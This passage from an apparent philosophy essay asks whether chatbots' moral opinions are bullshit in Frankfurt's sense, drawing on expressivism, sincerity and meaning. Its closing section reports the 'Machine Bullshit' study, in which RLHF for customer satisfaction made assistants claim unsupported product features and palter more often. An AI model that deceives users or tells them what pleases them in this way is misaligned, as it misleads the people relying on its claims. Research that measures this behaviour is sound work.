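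But a model's owners do have motives. Suppose a call-center manager tells his staff to say whatever keeps customers on the line. He never hears most of the calls, and he does not care whether anything said on them is true. A company that tuned its chatbot's moral opinions to keep subscribers happy would be in much the same position. The ulterior motive would belong to people, so the charge would not require the machine to intend anything. This seems to be the best answer to Routledge, and to the general objection that the machine lacks intentions.

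One drawback of this view is that the charge depends on how a particular company behaves. A developer that tries hard to get moral questions right but has no good way of doing so is not indifferent, just as a doctor can be incompetent without being indifferent to her patients' health. Two chatbots could therefore give the same answer about factory farming, word for word, and only one answer would be bullshit.

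In a reply to a critic, Frankfurt wrote that bullshit is still bullshit when someone else repeats it, provided that whoever originated it did not care whether it was true. Models learned to condemn factory farming from writers, many of them campaigners and philosophers who cared very much whether what they wrote was true. But a chatbot usually produces new sentences instead of repeating theirs, and the writers' concern for truth does not automatically carry over to the new sentences.

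*The Polite Liar* describes "bullshit without bullshitter," arguing that a system is already bullshitting if its reward function is indifferent to truth. But a reward function is a scoring rule, and it can be indifferent to truth only in the sense that it doesn't score accuracy. It is clearer to say that people chose a rule that leaves out accuracy, and to ask why they did.

Sariyar (2026), in *Large language models as cognitive shortcuts*, would drop the word "bullshit" because it hides what makes chatbots useful. On this account, a model helps people by approximating "what is expected to be expected," which produces continuations they can build on. This description attributes no belief or intention to the model. Applied to a moral opinion, however, it is close to the charge of bullshit, because Frankfurt's Fourth of July orator also says what his audience thinks a patriot is expected to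 say.

Tigard (2025), in *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm*, thinks recent critics have been too quick to call bullshit on chatbots, because language models lack the aims and intentions of Frankfurt's bullshitter. He says that anyone making the charge should first understand how the models work, what they produce, and what bullshit is. He also suggests that if people benefit from a chatbot and nobody is harmed, there may be no need to interfere.

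That last suggestion is about what to do, and it does not settle whether the output is bullshit. A eulogy by a minister who never met the dead man may be bullshit and still comfort the family. It is also hard to be sure that moral advice harms nobody, because much of it concerns people outside the conversation. A daughter who reads that it is fine to move her mother into a care home may feel much better, but her mother suffers if the answer is wrong.

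### Whether the words mean anything

Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025) defend a more radical version of the point about speech. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, they argue that a chatbot's sentences have no literal meaning. If they are right, a chatbot's "Factory farming is wrong" would be like the stones that spell "hi," and would make no claim whose truth anyone could be indifferent to.

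The first of two premises in Hattangadi and Schoubye's argument is that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only because of what the speaker intends. Suppose Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window" and means the animal. If the object in the window is a cricket bat, she has said something false, even if everyone around her can see the cricket bat and takes her to mean that. Hattangadi and Schoubye extend the point from ambiguous words to all words, because any string of sounds could belong to countless possible languages and only a speaker's attitudes tie it to one of them. These attitudes can be implicit. It is enough that Sita's thought about a flying mammal leads her to say "bat."

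The other premise is that language models lack even implicit intentions of this kind. A model receives text as numbered tokens and is trained only on which tokens tend to follow which. Hattangadi and Schoubye also point out that sampling can make a model produce contradictory answers to the same question, whereas Sita may choose among several ways to express one thought. Their point applies to a chatbot that outputs "wrong" on seven runs and "fine" on three.

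Part of the case for this second premise is weak. Hattangadi and Schoubye say that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, whether the word refers to the animal or to the sports equipment. That is true of the vector that enters the model. Later layers combine it with information from the surrounding words, so the model represents "bat" differently in a passage about caves than in one about cricket. Such a representation may not be an intention, but it could do some of the disambiguation that they think requires one.

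Mandelkern and Linzen reject the first premise. They imagine Lucy, who has never heard of Peano until she reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel proved it, so when Lucy repeats the claim to her math teacher, she says something false about Peano. Her word refers to him because she got it from a community that uses it for him. Language models get their words from the same community. Hattangadi and Schoubye answer with a case from Saul Kripke, in which someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. They conclude that to borrow a word's reference, a speaker must intend to keep using the word as others do.

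Training pushes a model to keep using words as others do, and nothing suggests that a chatbot's "wrong" has come to refer to something else, as "Napoleon" does when someone gives that name to a pet aardvark. Mandelkern and Linzen admit that they cannot show that models have the minimal intention needed to use words as others do, but they see no clear argument that models cannot have it.

This dispute may matter less for moral opinions than it seems to. When Hattangadi and Schoubye say that it is indeterminate what a model's "tall" means, they set aside cases in which the output relies on the user's prompt. A user who asks "Is factory farming morally wrong?" has ruled out the legal sense of "wrong," and a reply of "Yes, it is wrong" can take over that moral sense. Their general argument would still imply that the reply means nothing. But they accept that people can get true beliefs and even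 knowledge from chatbot output by reading it as ordinary language. If so, then even if the chatbot means nothing by its words, a reader can ask, as Fisher does, whether the process behind the output was sensitive to whether the sentence, read as ordinary English, is true.

### What chatbot apologies have in common with moral opinions

Magnus and colleagues provide the closest worked case of first-person moral speech by a chatbot. In one of their examples, a user tells Microsoft Copilot that one of its answers, which he does not describe, was wrong and cost him $130. Copilot replies that it is really sorry, understands how frustrating this is, and wants to help make things right. Magnus and colleagues compare this reply to the recording that apologizes for the delay while you wait for your bank to pick up. At the other extreme is what the philosopher Nick Smith calls a categorical apology,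 in which someone accepts responsibility, identifies the principle they broke, commits to reform and feels real regret. Copilot's words resemble a categorical apology, but Magnus and colleagues argue that they amount at most to the kind in the bank's recording.

Some of their reasons apply only to apologies. Apologizing is a performative act, like an umpire's call, so it requires a certain standing as well as the right beliefs. A spectator can think that a runner was out, but only an umpire can call him out. Having an opinion about factory farming requires no such standing.

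Magnus and colleagues' argument about first-person beliefs applies almost unchanged to "I think." A chatbot produces first-person sentences because its training data is full of them, and they point out that echoing such sentences does not give anyone first-person beliefs. If you hear someone say "I am angry," you conclude that the speaker is angry, not that you are. This does not prove that a model can never have such beliefs, since children also learn "I think" from other people. But a child's use of the phrase comes to depend on what the child thinks, and we need evidence to show that a model's use depends on any state of the model.

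In one of their exchanges, a user asked a chatbot built on Meta's Llama model why it would not provide links to its sources. It replied that links might violate copyright or look like endorsements. When the user objected that this made no sense, it withdrew both explanations and said it had no insight into the reasons for the policy. If a chatbot says "I think factory farming is wrong because it causes suffering," and the "because" is meant to explain how it arrived at that view, the explanation could be just as empty.

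Bullshit is often about the speaker, which matters for the charge against language models. The philosopher Kotzee notes that Frankfurt built on Max Black's account of humbug. According to Black, people who use humbug mainly aim to deceive others about their own thoughts, feelings or attitudes, not about the world. A chatbot may have no aims, but it can still misdescribe itself by saying "I think".

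Magnus and colleagues also argue that chatbots lack the moral agency that apologies require, since they cannot make plans or sustain long-term relationships, and many of them retain nothing from one chat to the next. This is a smaller problem for moral opinions. Someone who apologizes commits to changing, and a chatbot that forgets the conversation cannot keep that commitment. Giving a moral opinion commits the speaker, roughly, to giving the same verdict tomorrow unless she learns something new, which a model with fixed parameters could do without memory.

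They do allow that apologetic output could become informative. If a chatbot apologized more profusely for graver mistakes, and refused to apologize when it had made none, users could learn something from its apologies about what had happened. Moral opinions could be useful in the same way. If a chatbot condemned worse practices more strongly, and kept to its verdict when a user complained without giving a reason, a reader could learn from its opinions even if no speaker with intentions had produced them.

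### Could it all be a bull session?

Someone who accepts that chatbots have no beliefs might use this to defend them against the charge. Frankfurt does not count a bull session as bullshit, because everyone in it understands that the speakers are not committed to what they say. Similarly, if everyone understands that a chatbot has no beliefs, then it deceives no one when it says "I think factory farming is wrong."

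Some users may not understand this. Magnus and colleagues cite research suggesting that people respond to chatbots partly according to how human and empathic they seem, and that users prefer chatbot apologies that include explanation and empathy. They add that such words may not feel empty during the conversation, even to people who would dismiss them as empty on reflection. Some companies encourage this response. Replika's maker, for example, advertises the companion chatbot as "the AI companion who cares."

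The finding that ChatGPT's moral advice swayed people more than they realized is harder to interpret, because remarks in a bull session can change minds too. Landes, who believes that language models bullshit, once had GPT-4o generate advice on some moral dilemmas for a research project. One piece of advice was so trenchant that he said "oh" aloud, and his uncertainty about the dilemma disappeared. The content persuaded him without his supposing that the model meant it, as an idea that a friend tries out in a bull session might.

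So the defense can hold even though chatbots influence people. It fails when people rely on the chatbot to have considered the matter, as someone deciding about her mother's care home may well do. If anything, the usual notice that a chatbot can make mistakes strengthens the impression that it has considered the matter, since we normally say that people make mistakes when they are trying to get something right.

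In a bull session, the speaker also finds out how it feels to say something and how others react. With a chatbot, only the user can find this out. That may be enough for the exchange to count as a bull session if the user sets the terms. Suppose a vegetarian asks for the best case against her own view, in the first person, and the chatbot produces "I think factory farming is fine, because it makes food cheap for people who need it." She knows that this is a try-out, and it is no more bullshit than her friends' arguments in a bull session. The bull-session defense does not apply if a school cook planning next year's menus asks a sincere question and gets the same sentence.

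## Can a moral opinion be true or false, and does the charge depend on it?

Someone could concede that nothing inside a chatbot weighs whether eating meat is wrong and still deny that its opinion is bullshit, on the ground that there is no truth here for the chatbot to neglect. The argument is short:

1. Bullshit is speech produced without concern for whether it is true.
2. Moral sentences are neither true nor false.
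3. So moral opinions cannot be bullshit.

Philosophers have defended the second premise since at least the 1930s, long before anyone could apply it to chatbots.

### Who accepts the second premise

The best-known defense of the view that moral opinions are neither true nor false is in A. J. Ayer's *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). Ayer held that a statement about the world is meaningful only if experience could count for or against it, and he could think of no experience that would test "Stealing money is wrong." Moralists who claim to know such things by intuition contradict one another with equal certainty. He concluded that "wrong" adds nothing to the factual content of a sentence. If he tells someone "You acted wrongly in stealing that money," he states only that the person stole the money, and the rest is like a tone of horror or extra exclamation marks. On his view, "Stealing money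 is wrong" states no fact, so nobody can verify it, just as nobody can verify a cry of pain.

Philosophers call this view emotivism. Charles Stevenson, its other main early defender, began from how people ordinarily use moral words rather than from a theory of meaning, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism*. He distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude, in which one person is for something and the other is against it, and he thought moral disputes involve both.

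Emotivism is an early form of expressivism, the view that moral sentences express attitudes and do not describe moral facts. Later expressivists replaced the feelings in Ayer's account with more structured attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* describes Allan Gibbard's 1990 version, in which someone who calls an action irrational expresses acceptance of norms that forbid it. On this view, an action is wrong roughly if it would be rational to feel guilty for doing it and to resent others who did it. In 2003 Gibbard replaced acceptance of norms with a state of mind more like a plan. Simon Blackburn's version, which he calls quasi-realism, aims to show that we are entitled to talk as if moral claims were true or false, even though no moral facts underlie them.

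Other philosophers reject the second premise. Realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of anyone's attitudes. Subjectivists and relativists think moral claims are true or false depending on what a speaker or group approves of. J. L. Mackie, the best-known error theorist, agreed with Ayer that there are no moral facts but thought that moral sentences are still claims about such facts, so claims such as "Stealing is wrong" are all false. The argument therefore depends on some form of expressivism, and even many expressivists are now hesitant to accept the second premise.

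### What the argument would excuse

If Ayer was right, the argument excuses every human speaker as well. A senator who calls a rival's vote shameful because a consultant suggested the word would be as innocent of bullshit as someone who had thought about the question for a week. The argument would also excuse half of what Frankfurt's orator says. He calls the country great and blessed, and Frankfurt lists whether the country is great among the things the orator could have lied about. But "great" is a value word, so on Ayer's view nobody could lie or bullshit about that.

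A small change in the definition has the opposite result. Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that a speaker who does not intend to convey truths is indifferent to them. If so, all of an emotivist's moral opinions are soft bullshit, however heartfelt, because she does not think they convey truths. She can avoid this by reserving the word "bullshit" for sentences that can be true or false. But then she has cleared chatbots by choosing how to use a word, and she still has no way to tell the senator from the monk. People do tell them apart, so she needs to explain what the senator has done wrong.

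The argument also doesn't apply to much of a typical moral answer. In Ayer's example, "You stole that money" is still a factual claim when the speaker adds that it was wrong. Likewise, when a chatbot calls eating factory-farmed meat wrong because of the suffering it causes, the argument applies at most to the verdict that eating this meat is wrong. The claim about suffering is still true or false, and so is "I think," if it reports a state of the speaker. Ayer allows that people can express a feeling by reporting it, as when someone says "I am bored," and such a report can be false.

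Ayer's account of moral disagreement makes even that protection less valuable. He claimed that people never really dispute questions of value. When they seem to, they are arguing about someone's motives, an act's effects or its special circumstances, in the hope that a person who accepts the facts will come to share their attitude. If the other person accepts all the facts and still disagrees, they give up arguing and resort to abuse. This is surely too strong, since people do argue about principles. But if it is even roughly right, most of what a reader can learn from a moral answer comes from its factual claims. A chatbot that invents a figure for how much space a hen has, to support its verdict on eggs, can be charged with bullshit about a matter of fact.

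### Calling a moral sentence true

Expressivists can call moral sentences true without accepting moral facts if they are minimalists about truth. Minimalists hold that calling a sentence true does little more than assert it, an idea that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Frank Ramsey in 1927. Paul Horwich has extended this treatment from truth to propositions, which are what sentences are supposed to state. An expressivist who disapproves of stealing and says "Stealing is wrong" can then also say "It is true that stealing is wrong", which only repeats the first statement with more emphasis.

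Crispin Wright's version is slightly richer. *The truth about deflationism* (1995), which discusses his work, reports that he takes "is true" and "is warrantedly assertible" to coincide as norms. A speaker trying to say what is true will choose the same sentences as one trying to say what she has warrant for. But Wright distinguishes this view from deflationism, which treats truth as only a device for endorsing sentences and which he considers unstable. A claim can be warranted today and turn out to be false, so truth seems to be a standard in its own right.

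On either version, caring whether "Eating this meat is wrong" is true is just caring whether eating this meat is wrong. An expressivist can care about that and notice when someone else doesn't, so her version of the charge against chatbots looks much like a realist's.

This assumes that moral sentences are truth-apt, meaning that they can be true or false. Some minimalists think they are, simply because we can negate them, put them after "if," and follow shared standards in using them. *Minimalism and truth aptness*, by Frank Jackson, Graham Oppy and Michael Smith (1994), takes no side on whether truth is minimal but argues that truth-aptness is not. One reason to agree is the connection between assertion and belief. A person who sincerely asserts something believes it, and a belief is more than whatever state happens to go with a declarative sentence. Beliefs are supposed to fit the world,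 whereas desires are supposed to get the world to fit them. If moral judgments are more like desires, the grammar of moral sentences does not make them beliefs. Jackson later decided that the paper had overlooked a point about how speakers represent their own attitudes, but he stood by its criticism of minimalism about truth-aptness.

In *The moral belief problem*, Sinclair (2006) offers expressivists a compromise. He calls a state a minimal belief if people express it by sincerely asserting a sentence with the right grammar and standards of use. A robust belief has some further property, which he looks for in the idea that beliefs aim at truth. Expressivists can then say that people have moral beliefs only in the minimal sense.

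The charge against chatbots can survive even if Jackson, Oppy and Smith are right, because it can be stated without the word "true." People say things like "I wonder whether lying is wrong," which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among the sentences that expressivists have to explain. Expressivists can't simply say that it expresses disapproval of lying, since someone who is still wondering may not disapprove. Peter Geach raised the same difficulty with a conditional: if tormenting the cat is bad, then so is getting your little brother to torment it. A person can accept this without disapproving of tormenting cats. Blackburn once suggested that such a conditional expresses approval of letting one disapproval follow from the other. On this account, someone who accepts it and disapproves of tormenting the cat, but doesn't mind getting his brother to do it, has what Blackburn calls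 "a fractured sensibility."

This proposal is disputed, but every expressivist needs some account of what it is to wonder whether something is wrong. With one, she can also describe a speaker who says that something is wrong without ever having wondered whether it is. The reconstructed argument against chatbots depends only on whether the question of wrongness governed the output, and an expressivist can ask that too.

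An expressivist can even describe a concern to get things right. Suikkanen, in *The Subjectivist Consequences of Expressivism*, explains that for Blackburn, when I say I might be mistaken about eating meat, I mean roughly that my attitude might differ from the one I would have if my moral outlook were of a kind I approve of. Blackburn writes of taking "all possible opportunities for improvement of attitude." The monk does this when he learns more about the vote and imagines himself in the place of the people it affects. The senator doesn't bother, which for an expressivist is the counterpart of indifference to truth.

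### Disapproval that nobody checked

Expressivists can also criticize the senator more directly, by saying that he condemned the vote without caring whether he disapproved of it. To assess this criticism, we need to know what makes an expression of disapproval sincere. Eriksson (2009) begins *Straight talk* with the answer most philosophers give, which he takes from John Searle. On this account, speech is sincere if the speaker is in the state of mind it expresses. "Thanks" is sincere if the speaker is grateful, and on an expressivist view "That's wrong" is sincere if the speaker disapproves.

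A speaker can fall short of this without lying. Eriksson observes that "Hurrah" can be insincere but cannot be a lie, because it reports nothing. A speaker can also be careless about it. At a dinner party where everyone is condemning a film director, one guest might say "Appalling, really" because it fits the mood of the table. He hasn't asked himself whether he is appalled, though he might find on reflection that he is. He is careless about his own attitudes much as Pascal, in her remark about the run-over dog, was careless about the facts about dogs. If her remark was bullshit, it seems natural to call his bullshit too.

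This version of the charge is harder to answer on a chatbot's behalf than one about truth. A pocket calculator needs no attitudes, because its displays only have to depend on the right arithmetic. Similarly, a model with no attitudes could in principle produce moral verdicts that depend on the right features of each case, and that might be enough to answer a realist. It would not be enough for an expressivist who thinks that "wrong" expresses disapproval, because she would still ask whose disapproval the verdict expressed. The word can have its usual meaning without expressing anyone's attitude, just as "Thanks" conventionally expresses gratitude even when the speaker feels none, but the chatbot would then be using an expression of disapproval without disapproving.

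How serious this is depends on which attitude expressivists think moral words express. If Ayer is right that they express feelings, a chatbot needs feelings, and it is very doubtful that any chatbot has them. Gibbard's view that they express plans requires less, because a program might contain something that works like a plan whether or not it feels anything. R. M. Hare, who thought moral judgments were a kind of universal command, held that a person who sincerely accepts one is disposed to act on it. Chatbots now carry out tasks as well as answer questions, so we can ask whether their verdicts guide what they do. Suppose a chatbot calls factory farming wrong whenever someone asks. If an office manager has it order lunch without mentioning meat, and it orders the cheapest chicken without comment, its verdict does not seem to express anything like a plan. This evidence is not conclusive, because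 a vegetarian who works as a waiter also serves meat.

This chatbot resembles the amoralist, a figure philosophers have argued about, who says that stealing is wrong but has no inclination to avoid it. Hare replied that such a person uses "wrong" as if in quotation marks, to mean what other people call wrong. Ayer had similarly distinguished between using "That is wrong" to express a moral judgment and using it to state that a kind of conduct offends the moral sense of a particular society, which is an ordinary sociological claim.

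If a chatbot's moral verdicts are read as allusions to what people think, they are true or false, and many are probably true, since models learn from an enormous record of what people condemn. But a user who asks whether eating meat is wrong already knows that many people say it is. If the answer "I think it's wrong" only alludes to their opinion, the chatbot has passed off a remark about other people as its own view.

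### Knowing what one disapproves of

Searle's condition has well-known counterexamples. In one of Eriksson's cases, Michael mistakenly believes that he likes cherries, and when someone asks, he says "Cherries, yummy." He is presenting himself honestly, even though he lacks the liking that his words express. Sara likes vanilla ice cream but believes that she doesn't. She praises it to get past the guards at a factory that she wants to shut down. Her words express a liking that she does have, but she is trying to deceive the guards. Cases like these led the philosopher Michael Ridge to define a speaker as sincere if she believes that she is in the state that she believes her words express.

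Eriksson thinks that "sincere" covers several ideas, each useful for a different purpose. When we praise or blame people for how they communicate, he suggests, we also expect them to have some justification for presenting themselves as they do. His example is David, who has been unfaithful many times and promises his wife again that he will stop. David believes that he intends to stop, but his record gives him little reason to think he can keep the promise, so it seems less than fully sincere. The promise would seem more sincere if he had just finished treatment.

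These refinements do not make it easier for a chatbot to be sincere. On Ridge's definition, it must have a belief about its own attitudes, which requires some conception of itself. If sincerity also requires justification, the chatbot must have some basis for saying "I think." If a model outputs "wrong" on seven runs and "fine" on three, its record should worry its users much as David's should worry his wife.

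Perhaps chatbots can be neither sincere nor insincere. Eriksson notes that Ridge's definition may imply this about very young children, who have no conception of their own minds, and he is inclined to accept that implication. He also discusses a history student who recites the lecturer's account of the American Civil War in an exam without being convinced by it. The philosopher Richard Moran calls the student insincere. Eriksson replies that the question of sincerity doesn't arise, because the teacher only wants to know whether the student has understood the lectures.

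The comparison with the student helps a chatbot only when its user, like the teacher, is not asking for the speaker's own view. The comparison with young children is a stronger defense, but it would clear chatbots only of insincerity. Frankfurt remarks in a footnote that people can hardly be insincere by accident, so if bull had to be insincere, nobody could produce it inadvertently. He holds that the essence of bullshit is indifference to truth, not insincerity. An expressivist can likewise set insincerity aside and ask whether any of the speaker's attitudes helped determine the verdict, even if the speaker has no conception of itself.

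### A dispute that leaves the charge standing

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit (1998), in *A problem for expressivism*, use the requirement of self-knowledge against expressivism. They start from John Locke's observation that people cannot agree to use a word for something they know nothing about. If someone asks you to call a certain shape "Fred" but won't let you see it, you can't agree to do so. So if English speakers use "good" to express approval, they must be able to recognize approval in themselves, and they use the word sincerely only when they believe that they approve. They argue that this belief gives "That is good" truth conditions. The sentence is true if the speaker approves and false otherwise, so expressivism becomes subjectivism.

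Jackson and Pettit deny that expressivists can avoid this result by comparing moral sentences to "Boo" or to commands. They argue that if "Boo" is neither true nor false, that is only because its connection with our feelings is too loose, and expressivists cannot say the same about the moral words they use in careful books on ethics. Jackson and Pettit are also willing to call the command "Shut the door" true whenever the speaker really is commanding someone to shut it.

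That last claim is hard to accept, and Ridge (1999) uses a similar case to show where the argument goes wrong. By a firm convention, someone who asks "Have you stopped smoking?" expresses the belief that the other person used to smoke, but the question is neither true nor false. A sentence can therefore express a belief that does not supply its truth conditions. Suikkanen reports another of Ridge's examples. To say sincerely that grass is green, I may have to believe that I believe it, but the color of the grass makes my statement true. James Dreier adds that if "Open the door!" were true whenever the speaker was giving a command, we could validly infer from it "Therefore, I have commanded something," but this hardly counts as an inference.

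These replies seem right, so an expressivist need not become a subjectivist. But neither conclusion does much to defend chatbots against the charge of bullshit. If Jackson and Pettit are right, moral opinions are true or false even on the emotivist's account of what they express, and the argument's second premise is false. If Ridge is right, the premise may be true, but a sincere speaker must still believe that she disapproves of something before she calls it wrong. Either way, someone who calls something wrong without caring whether she disapproves of it is at fault.

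Locke's point also brings out something odd about how a language model learns the word "wrong." On Jackson and Pettit's account, people learn to use the word for an attitude they can recognize in themselves. A model instead learns which words tend to appear around "wrong." It can do this without any acquaintance with disapproval, so even if the word keeps its ordinary meaning, a model's competence with it is no evidence that the model disapproves of anything.

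### Frankfurt on being true to oneself

Frankfurt objects to giving up correctness for sincerity, arguing that we exist as conscious beings only in response to other things and so cannot know ourselves without knowing them. He adds that our natures are "elusively insubstantial," less stable than those of other things.

Frankfurt concludes that sincerity is bullshit insofar as our natures are elusive and unstable. But some attitudes are fairly stable. A woman who has refused to eat meat for thirty years, and has quarreled with her family about it, can report her disapproval about as reliably as her address.

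Expressivists do not have to make the retreat that Frankfurt describes. They can accept that there are facts about farms without supposing that facts about the self are any firmer. Ayer insisted that a moral verdict is not a report on the speaker's feelings. Frankfurt is criticizing the person who says "There's no right answer, but this is what I honestly feel" and supposes that he can no longer be wrong, when he can still be wrong about what he feels.

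Prefacing a verdict with "this is only my own view" makes a chatbot seem modest and may help by warning readers not to defer to it, but it also replaces a claim about meat with a claim about the model. Frankfurt's condition is more likely to hold for the model than for the woman, because the model's verdict may change with the wording of a question or from one run to the next. Even a consistent verdict would not justify everything that chatbots say about themselves. Pascal did feel bad, and Frankfurt's Wittgenstein objected because her description claimed more than that. Similarly, if a model has a stable tendency to condemn factory farming, "I find factory farming deeply troubling" would still describe that tendency far more specifically than anything known about the model supports.

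### If all moral claims are false, or true only for someone

An error theorist thinks every claim that meat-eating is wrong is false, but she can still recognize bullshit. On her view, a campaigner who has studied farms for years and believes that they are wrong is like an alchemist who sincerely believes that he can make gold. Both are mistaken, but neither is bullshitting. The alchemist's assistant, who makes up recipes to impress visitors, is bullshitting. So the charge can still separate speakers who attend to the question from those who don't. But it becomes awkward to say what successful attention would look like, because a model that got the matter right would conclude that nothing is morally wrong.

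Frankfurt says that someone who no longer believes it possible to tell true statements from false ones can either stop making assertions or go on making assertions that can only be bullshit. This fits a moral skeptic, who thinks nobody can tell which acts are wrong, better than an error theorist, who thinks she can tell that no acts are wrong. If the error theorist goes on warning people that meat-eating is wrong and wants them to believe it, she is closer to a liar. Frankfurt's dilemma could also apply to a company that privately believed there was no way to tell better moral answers from worse ones. If it still trained its chatbot to give moral answers confidently, it would have chosen to go on bullshitting.

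For a subjectivist, "Eating meat is wrong" means that the speaker disapproves of it. On this view, people are almost infallible about ethics, since they are seldom mistaken about what they disapprove of, and Suikkanen regards this as a serious problem. A chatbot without attitudes, by contrast, would say something false every time it called an act wrong in its own voice, even if the act was torture.

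If moral truth depends on a group's standards, as some relativists hold, a chatbot has a better chance of getting it right. Survey researchers can find out what a group condemns, and a model trained on the group's writing may have learned much of it. But someone has to say which group is relevant. A chatbot may give users in Lagos and Oslo the same sentence about children's duties to aging parents, and it might be true by one society's standards and false by the other's. Some philosophers think a judgment can represent the world from a perspective without representing anything objective. Kölbel (2020), in *Perspectival representation and fallacies in metaethics*, says the prevailing theory of representation leaves out this possibility. If moral judgments represent the world this way, a chatbot's verdict needs a perspective too, and if the model adopts a new one for each user, it isn't obvious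 that any of them is its own.

### Do moral questions ask for facts?

Fisher's account of mindless bullshitting applies only to requests for facts, but Ayer's view of moral argument suggests that moral questions are often such requests. For example, a school cook who already thinks needless cruelty is wrong may ask "Is it wrong to buy these eggs?" because she doesn't know how the farm keeps its hens.

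Other people know what an act's effects will be and still want to know whether it is right. Jackson and Pettit mention two utilitarians, one of whom judges acts by total happiness and the other by average happiness. They can agree about all the effects of a policy that increases the population and still disagree about whether it is right. If one of them asks a chatbot who is right, a realist will say that he is asking for a fact. Gibbard would say that he is asking which norms to accept or what to do. A minimalist can say that he is asking for a fact in a thin sense, since putting "It is a fact that" before "The policy is right" adds no more than putting "It is true that" before it.

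It should be possible to apply Fisher's definition to moral opinions without first settling this dispute. She restricts it to fact-seeking prompts to exclude requests for fiction, but the cook and the utilitarian each want an answer that has been held to some standard. Each would feel let down to learn that different sampling would have produced the opposite verdict. It seems better, then, to apply the definition to any prompt that sincerely asks for an answer. The check Fisher requires would then vary with what the verdict is supposed to do.

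The table shows how the charge applies to "Eating factory-farmed meat is wrong" on each view. It leaves out the factual claim about suffering, which is true or false on every view.

| View | What the verdict does | Can the charge be stated? | What would rebut it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | States a fact that does not depend on anyone's attitudes | Yes: whether the practice is wrong did not govern the output | Evidence that the verdict depends on morally relevant features of the practice |
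| Group relativism | States that the practice violates a group's standards | Yes: no particular group's standards governed the output | An identified group whose standards the verdict follows |
| Subjectivism | Reports the speaker's disapproval | Yes: the report does not depend on any disapproval | Evidence of a stable attitude that produces the verdict |
| Error theory | States a falsehood | Yes, though falsity is not the fault | Evidence that the output depends on what a sincere but mistaken person would consider |
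| Emotivism | Expresses a feeling | Not as indifference to truth, but as indifference to whether the feeling is there | Evidence that the model has the feeling and that it produces the verdict |
| Quasi-realism with minimalism about truth | Expresses an attitude, and can be called true | Yes, both as indifference to truth and as indifference to whether the attitude is there | Evidence of a stable attitude that guides action and responds to reasons for changing it |

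## Testing whether moral answers track anything

Realists, relativists and expressivists disagree about what a moral verdict should depend on, but most of them could withdraw the charge of bullshit if they had the right evidence about what a chatbot's verdicts do depend on. Researchers have looked for this evidence by comparing a model's claims with the probabilities it assigns to them, and by changing a question to see whether the verdict changes.

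### The Bullshit Index

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, proposed a measure of indifference to truth that needs two numbers for each statement. One is $p$, the probability that the model assigns to the statement. They obtain it by asking the model a multiple-choice question about the statement and reading off the probability of the first token of its answer. The other is $y$, which is 1 if the model claims in conversation that the statement is true and 0 if it claims that the statement is false. Over a set of statements, the Bullshit Index is

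$$\mathrm{BI} = 1 - |r|, \qquad r = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma_p}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

Here $\mu_1$ is the average $p$ of the statements the model claims are true, $\mu_0$ is the average $p$ of those it claims are false, $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation of $p$ over all the statements, and $q$ is the share it claims are true. The quantity $r$ is the point-biserial correlation, the ordinary correlation coefficient when one variable has only two values.

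If a model affirms what it treats as probable and denies what it treats as improbable, $r$ is close to 1 and the index is close to 0. If its claims are unrelated to $p$, the index is close to 1. A model that consistently claims the opposite of what it treats as probable has an $r$ close to −1, so its index is also close to 0. That fits Frankfurt's view that liars, unlike bullshitters, keep track of the truth. Honest mistakes also score low, because when a model assigns a high probability to a falsehood and then asserts it, its claim still matches $p$.

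The value $p$, which Liang and colleagues call the model's internal belief, is a second answer to much the same question, given in a different setting. The index therefore measures how well a model's claims in conversation match the answers it gives when asked directly. This more modest reading is useful in ethics because an expressivist can accept the comparison without supposing that the model has beliefs or that there are moral facts.

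### A shopping assistant before and after RLHF

In the main experiment in *Machine Bullshit*, an AI assistant helps a customer choose among three products, such as televisions or vacuum cleaners. The customer sees only the prices and asks for a particular feature, while the assistant also has a table of features. The researchers made three versions of each of 1,200 scenarios, in which the table listed the cheapest product as having the feature, listed it as lacking the feature, or had no entry for it. They ran all 3,600 on two small models from Meta, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. Another language model classified what the assistant had claimed.

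After this training, Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had the feature in 84.5% of the scenarios where the table had no entry for it, up from 20.9%. Where the table showed that the product lacked the feature, the figure rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. Llama-2-7b's figures after training were similar, at 79.1% and 70.9%. In one exchange, a customer needed a microwave with a quick-start button. The trained model replied that all three microwaves had one and recommended the cheapest, although the table did not show whether that microwave had the button. By its own standard the training worked, since more than 80% of the trained model's replies got the top satisfaction rating.

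The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues found that the model's claims had changed much more than its probabilities. They conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the information it had in the table, not confused about the products. This is close to what Frankfurt describes and is the best experimental evidence that his concept applies to anything a language model does.

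The study also counted four rhetorical faults: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. It added two datasets for this, one with 2,400 scenarios covering 100 assistant roles, such as a car salesperson whose car has engine misfires, and one of political prompts. OpenAI's o3-mini judged the replies. RLHF increased all four faults, by 27% to 58% in the shopping scenarios but only by 4% to 10% in the other two datasets. The estimated harm of paltering to the shopper also rose, from 0.49 to 0.89 on the study's scale. Having models reason step by step did not reliably reduce the faults, and it raised GPT-4o-mini's rate of empty rhetoric by 20.9% and its rate of paltering by 11.5%.

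The political prompts come closest to moral questions. Among five larger models, the proportion of answers to political opinion questions containing weasel words ranged from 36% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 83% for GPT-4o-mini. When the prompt also expressed a left-leaning or right-leaning viewpoint, empty rhetoric rose from 4% to 36% of Llama-3.3-70b's answers, and paltering rose from 0% to 19%.

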